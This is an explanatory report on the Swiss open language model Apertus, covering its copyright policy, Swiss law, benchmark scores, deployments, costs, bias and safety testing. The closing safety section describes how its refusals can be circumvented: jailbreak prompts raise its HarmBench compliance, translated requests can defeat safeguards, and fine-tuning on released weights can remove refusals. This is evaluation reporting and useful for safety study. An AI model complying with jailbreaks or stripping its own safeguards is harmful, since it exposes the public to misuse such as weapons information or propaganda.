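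The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The Swiss National AI Institute said in July 2026 that it had not signed the code. It publishes a separate document, also called a code of practice, which sets out its own copyright policy. The summary for version 1.5 links to the document from the first release.

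The copyright policy has gaps in version 1.5. The institute reused its January 2025 list of opt-outs for data that runs to 28 April 2026, so older pages from sites that opted out during those 15 months could remain. The institute names only two image collections that it checked against the list and describes no such check for audio. EU law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, so these gaps are directly relevant to the duty to have a copyright policy.

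According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission's rules require providers who train a released model further to update the summary of its training data every six months, or sooner after a material change.

### From "compliant" to "responsible"

The project has changed how it describes its legal position. In June 2026 its website, then titled *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, had a section headed "Compliant at Scale", which described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the new website, *Open weights, open data, open science*, had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale". The section now refers to "innovative techniques to respect opt-outs, remove PII [personally identifiable information], and prevent memorization" and no longer mentions the Act.

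The model cards changed in the same way. On the first version's card, the Swiss AI Initiative listed "Compliant" as a key feature and described the training data as "fully compliant and open". On the version 1.5 card, it replaced these with "Responsible Development" and "fully open". It does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

The new wording is easier to defend because the team can document which techniques it used, whereas a regulator or court could find that a model does not meet the AI Act. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were already more careful in 2025, writing that their choices were "designed to" produce models that comply with the Act's data provisions. However, in the summary for version 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute still states that the Goldfish loss "disables verbatim memorization" of passages longer than 50 tokens, although the team's own tests found exceptions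 among famous texts.

### Training under Swiss copyright law

The AI Act does not apply within Switzerland, where the main legal question is whether developers may copy protected works to train a model. The universities had legal advice on this before the release. David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, lawyers at VISCHER who are listed as advisers in the Apertus report, examined the question in connection with a project of the ETH AI Center. *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Rosenthal and Veraldi, 2025) covers copyright, data protection, unfair competition and contract law, as well as websites' bans on crawlers and the liability of providers.

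They concluded that Swiss law does not prevent the training of large language models on publicly accessible content, even if the model memorises some of it, as Rosenthal wrote for VISCHER (2025). In *When media houses and AI providers clash*, the firm wrote that such training can, under certain conditions, be legal even where a site has opted out of crawling. On this view, the universities' opt-out filter went beyond what Swiss law requires. The firm added that copyright problems can arise when a model reproduces protected text word for word.

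This is the opinion of the project's own advisers, not a ruling or an official position of EPFL, ETH Zurich or the ETH Board. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reports that Swiss experts still disagree on whether training involves copying that could infringe copyright. Whether an exception to copyright applies also depends on the purpose of the copying. Slides from Lib4RI, a library shared by four Swiss research institutes, give the example of a professor who loads a textbook into an AI tool for students. For the science exception, the slides raise the question of what the research finding would be. That question is harder to answer for Apertus because the universities did research with it, including the memorisation tests, but also released it as a product for companies.

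A Swiss answer would not settle the matter abroad. Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) warns developers that Swiss copyright exceptions differ notably from the EU's rules on text and data mining. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, which had argued that OpenAI's models memorised and reproduced song lyrics by nine authors. The court found that the models had used the lyrics unlawfully, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). The ruling came from a court of first instance and concerned different models, but it shows that memorisation can have legal consequences in Germany, where people also download Apertus.

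### The Swiss debate on payment and consent

The Swiss parliament may change the rules. Its upper house, the Council of States, approved a motion by Petra Gössi, one of its members, to protect intellectual property better against use by AI. Baker McKenzie noted at that stage that the National Council, the lower house, could still reject or amend the motion, and thought a new law unlikely before 2027.

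The dispute is largely about money. Swiss media companies want payment for the use of their articles, and many block AI crawlers. VISCHER replies that payment should depend on how much the articles contribute to the finished model, and that this contribution is arguably small. The experiment by Fan and colleagues gives this some support, since removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data barely changed a small model's scores. But those tests measured general knowledge, and a model that answers questions about current events may depend much more on journalism.

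Rights holders point to the income they could lose. Swissinfo reported a 2024 estimate by the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies that AI could cut musicians' revenues by a quarter by 2028. That figure concerns competition from AI-generated music more than the value of any one song as training data, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, wants legal certainty that serves both innovation and the creative industries, according to *Copyright issues relating to the training and use of artificial intelligence* by the federal institute for intellectual property (IPI). The IPI is responsible for the work and has been preparing an impact assessment of several legal options. One is an exception that would allow training, with or without payment. Another would let a collecting society manage the rights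 and collect fees for many authors. The IPI would combine each option with an opt-out, so that rights holders could refuse and negotiate their own contracts.

The Apertus team could adapt to an opt-out fairly easily because it already filters by site, but a right to exclude individual works would also mean finding copies on other sites. Compulsory payment would be harder. A fee based on revenue might cost the universities little because they give the model away, but a fee based on the amount of text used could be high for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

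## Performance, use and later versions

Two of the promises made in 2023 were about use rather than disclosure. The model should work in several languages, and companies and public services should be able to use it directly. Whether they choose Apertus depends largely on how well it performs compared with other models they can download for free.

### Scores at release

In their 2025 report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with fully open and open-weight models on tests covering 94 languages. The table gives percentage scores for the chat versions of the larger Apertus model and three other models. OLMo 2, from Ai2, is fully open and less than half the size of the larger Apertus model. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight models about the same size as the larger Apertus model.

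| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge, 5 languages) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Global-MMLU (academic subjects, 15 languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects, English) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval (coding, best of ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
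| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |

Apertus's strongest results were on multilingual tests, though mostly in comparison with other fully open models. On XCOPA, which tests reasoning about cause and effect in several languages, the 70B base model scored 69.8%, the highest of all the models compared, including open-weight ones. Apertus also translated Romansh better than Llama 3.3. From standard Romansh into German, it scored 44.7 on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a translation matches a human one, against 35.6 for Llama. Translation into Romansh was much weaker. From German into Sursilvan, a regional variety, Apertus scored 15.2 and Llama 11.9.

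The team wrote that both sizes of the base model beat every other fully open model on both versions of INCLUDE. Its own figures show one exception, on the second version, where OLMo 2 32B scored 37.5% and the 8B model scored 37.3%.

Apertus trailed in mathematics, coding and reasoning. SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% on the coding and mathematics tests, against 54.4% for Apertus 70B. The team noted that most rivals, unlike Apertus, had gone through extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The licence filter on Apertus's post-training data probably explains little of the gap, since nearly all the loss in the team's trial was on one exam. Apertus was also weaker with long documents. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, it scored 81.9% at about 32,000 tokens,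 against 93.7% for Llama 3.3.

### A test with residents' questions

Since September 2025, the Zurich digital agency Liip has run Apertus 70B in a test version of ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions using the city's website. The regular version uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the same search software and documents. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026) draws on about 3,400 conversations with the test version and 39,000 with the regular one.

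On matched questions, 82% of Apertus's answers were acceptable, against 81% for GPT-4o-mini, but only 55% were good, against 72%. Apertus also scored 0.50 on faithfulness, a measure of how well an answer reflects the source documents, against 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini. Its answers were longer, and one quoted a population figure for Zurich from 2013. It declined to answer when asked in French whether it spoke French. However, it gave detailed, sourced rules for using the city's waste dump, which GPT-4o-mini replied that it could not provide.

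Liip calls this a practical report, not a scientific study. Software scored the answers, and the website and the model hosting changed during the test. GPT-4o-mini was also an old and inexpensive model by then, so the results do not show how far Apertus is from the best systems.

### Where Apertus stands in late 2026

Version 1 is now far behind. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino AI company that works with Apertus, estimated that the model was already about two years behind the best American models at launch. The release scores make this plausible, because Qwen2.5 was a year older than Apertus and still beat it on every test in the table. Martin Jaggi, the EPFL professor who co-leads the project, was more optimistic, though about fully open models in general rather than Apertus specifically. In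 an interview with the software company ti&m, he put them a few months behind open-weight models, and those a few months behind the commercial frontier.

Version 1.5 is harder to compare with other models. On its model card, the Swiss AI Initiative says the model performs comparably to others of similar size. The card lists dozens of tests but no scores, which are left for the overdue technical report. Among early users, Artificialy found version 1.5 much better at translation, images and reasoning, but still behind other open-weight models at agentic work (multi-step tasks a model carries out by itself). Liip told Swissinfo that the new version gives more useful answers and more readily indicates when it lacks information. It still lags in faithfulness, and Liip has not used Apertus in any client project.

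The Apertus team aims to provide trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on. Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", Imanol Schlag said in the CSCS announcement of version 1.5. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds that the project trains specialists by letting students work on a modern model, which few can do elsewhere.

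This is a fair answer to comparisons with ChatGPT, but not to comparisons with open-weight models, because a canton can also run Llama or Qwen on its own servers and keep its data private. Jaggi himself said that Apertus offers the same accessibility, adaptability and practical use as open-weight models. Apertus adds knowledge of the training data, so the choice depends on how much performance an organisation will give up for that.

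### Downloads and known uses

Jaggi cited 2.5 million downloads in the ti&m interview. The Hugging Face count had passed four million by September 2026, and in late October Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* put it at six million.

These numbers count file transfers, not people or organisations. A company may download the model again when it starts a new server, and an automated test may download it every night. Some downloaded copies may never be used. The numbers also miss some use, because one copy can serve thousands of people, and people who use Apertus through a website don't download it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derivative models. He accepts that it is still unclear how far the model's potential is turning into use and value.

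The canton of Ticino is the best-documented user. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton's computer centre installed a closed, in-house translation tool based on Apertus. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages and cannot easily send them to a commercial service. The company Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for such work, especially with Switzerland's national languages. It has a commercial interest in Apertus, but its view is consistent with the model's multilingual scores.

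The Basel online news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news for its daily newsletter. Its journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare what politicians said with what they later did. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models. This is a research use and does not show that doctors rely on Apertus.

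Developers abroad have also built on Apertus. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Current AI chose it as the foundation of its chatbot, Alpha Chat. Petersen notes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that EPFL does not operate the chatbot.

Some reported uses are still trials. Jaggi mentioned pilots at the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich, but the web address he gave for the Zurich pilot belongs to Liip's test site, which Liip describes as its own reference implementation.

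### Feedback from Lumo users

In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 as an option in Lumo, its privacy-focused AI assistant. Anchisi (2026) writes in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that this makes the model available to tens of millions of users, but does not say how many have chosen it. Lumo encrypts conversations, but users can choose to send anonymised feedback on Apertus's answers, which Proton can share with the research team. The researchers had no such feedback before, while commercial developers collect it from millions of people.

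Proton and the universities have promised this feedback to the researchers but not to the public, so it is unclear whether anyone will publish it. Publishing it could compromise privacy, because a conversation can identify someone even without a name. But if the team trains a later Apertus on unpublished feedback, outsiders will not be able to inspect that part of its training data.

### Updates since the first release

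On 15 June 2026, the team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models made to demonstrate two ways of fitting a model onto modest hardware. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, 8 billion weights take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July. It added:

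- image and audio input, although Public AI calls the audio experimental and the model still produces only text;
- step-by-step reasoning, as an optional thinking mode;
- a context of 262,144 tokens, four times as much text as the first version could handle at once;
- better instruction-following and better use of outside tools, such as web search.

The model cannot yet use its thinking mode and tools together. Even so, the two releases delivered much of what the team had listed in 2025 as future work, including distillation, reasoning and input other than text.

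The release schedule is less certain. Nearly eleven months passed between the first version and version 1.5. The team plans two releases a year, so the next weights are due by late January 2027. Jaggi told ti&m that an entirely new foundation model would come towards the end of 2026, with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, so that a large model costs less to run. By September, the official roadmap listed Apertus 2.0 for 2027.

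### Computing time, money and partners

Public institutions carry most of the cost. CSCS granted the computing time on Alps, and the Università della Svizzera italiana (2025) credits the Swiss Confederation with funding the project. The main training run of the 70B model took about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that they could now repeat it in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs:

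4,096 GPUs × 560 watts × 2,160 hours ≈ 5 gigawatt-hours.

SATW puts the electricity bill for training at more than one million francs. The research that others could have done on the same machines may be a greater loss than the money. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to allocate them.

Industry partners mainly make the model available to users. Swisscom offered access to Apertus from the first day. It is unclear how much money, if any, Swisscom contributes as a strategic partner. Public AI is the official deployer outside Switzerland, and the Swiss hosting company Infomaniak runs the copy that Liip uses.

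### Bias

In December 2025 Swissinfo journalists tried a few prompts on Apertus for the article *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. They asked it to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, and it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. For a cleaner who has three children and loves to cook, it produced a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. Like ChatGPT, Apertus tended to describe women and gay people in emotional terms and men in terms of competence, though it added a warning against stereotypes.

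Swissinfo's test was informal, and it did not report how many prompts it used or how often the stereotypes appeared. In the team's own results, Apertus 70B did worse than Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 32B on BBQ, an English test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when answering questions. It scored 67.4%, compared with 72.0% and 76.6% respectively.

Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the team had filtered the data before training but had not specifically addressed gender inclusivity in the first version. She said the team would be interested in working with experts on later versions. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang argues that transparency can expose the value judgements behind a model's filtering and alignment but cannot settle them. Openness lets researchers look for the causes by checking how the training text describes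 engineers and cleaners, but someone still has to do that work and change the next version.

### Safety tests and the risk of misuse

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The Apertus team therefore put more effort into filtering the training data than into safety training. The team chose not to build in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and left that protection to the companies that deploy the model.

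The test results reflect this choice. Apertus 70B complied with 31.9% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test. It complied with 10.3% of plain requests but 36.2% of those that used known jailbreaks. EuroLLM 22B, another fully open multilingual model, complied with 8.0% of all requests, Qwen2.5 72B with 10.6% and Llama 3.3 with 38.8%. Apertus produced toxic text unprompted in only 0.2% of cases, but it was worse than every open-weight model tested at recognising implicit toxicity in what others wrote.

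Most safety tests are in English, so the team also used LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages. The results differed little across languages, which is reassuring because translating a request can defeat some models' safeguards. But the training data contains 1,811 languages, nearly all of which LinguaSafe doesn't cover. The team also tested the model manually on high-risk subjects, including weapons, medical disinformation and influence campaigns in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified a delay.

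Separate filtering software can help protect a chatbot that a company runs itself. LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* (2025) found that Apertus alone rejected at most 21.2% of attacks, similar to other open models. With the added software, it rejected up to 99%, with little effect on ordinary questions. LatticeFlow AI sells evaluations of this kind. The result also applies only where the operator wants the filter, and a criminal with a private copy would leave it out.

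*Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) explains that open models could help defenders keep up with faster, more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. This risk of misuse is the main objection to open weights. Defenders can run an open model on their own systems without sending details of their weaknesses to an outside company. Auditors gain more from Apertus than from a model that releases only its weights, because they can also examine its training data.

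For now, Apertus probably adds little to the danger of cyberattacks, because attackers can already download models that are better at coding and agentic work. This is less certain for propaganda in less common languages, where Apertus may do better than its rivals and where the team saw a new risk. The risks could also grow as later versions improve. The team lists tests of hazardous knowledge and multilingual jailbreaks among its evaluations of version 1.5, but it released the weights before publishing the results.
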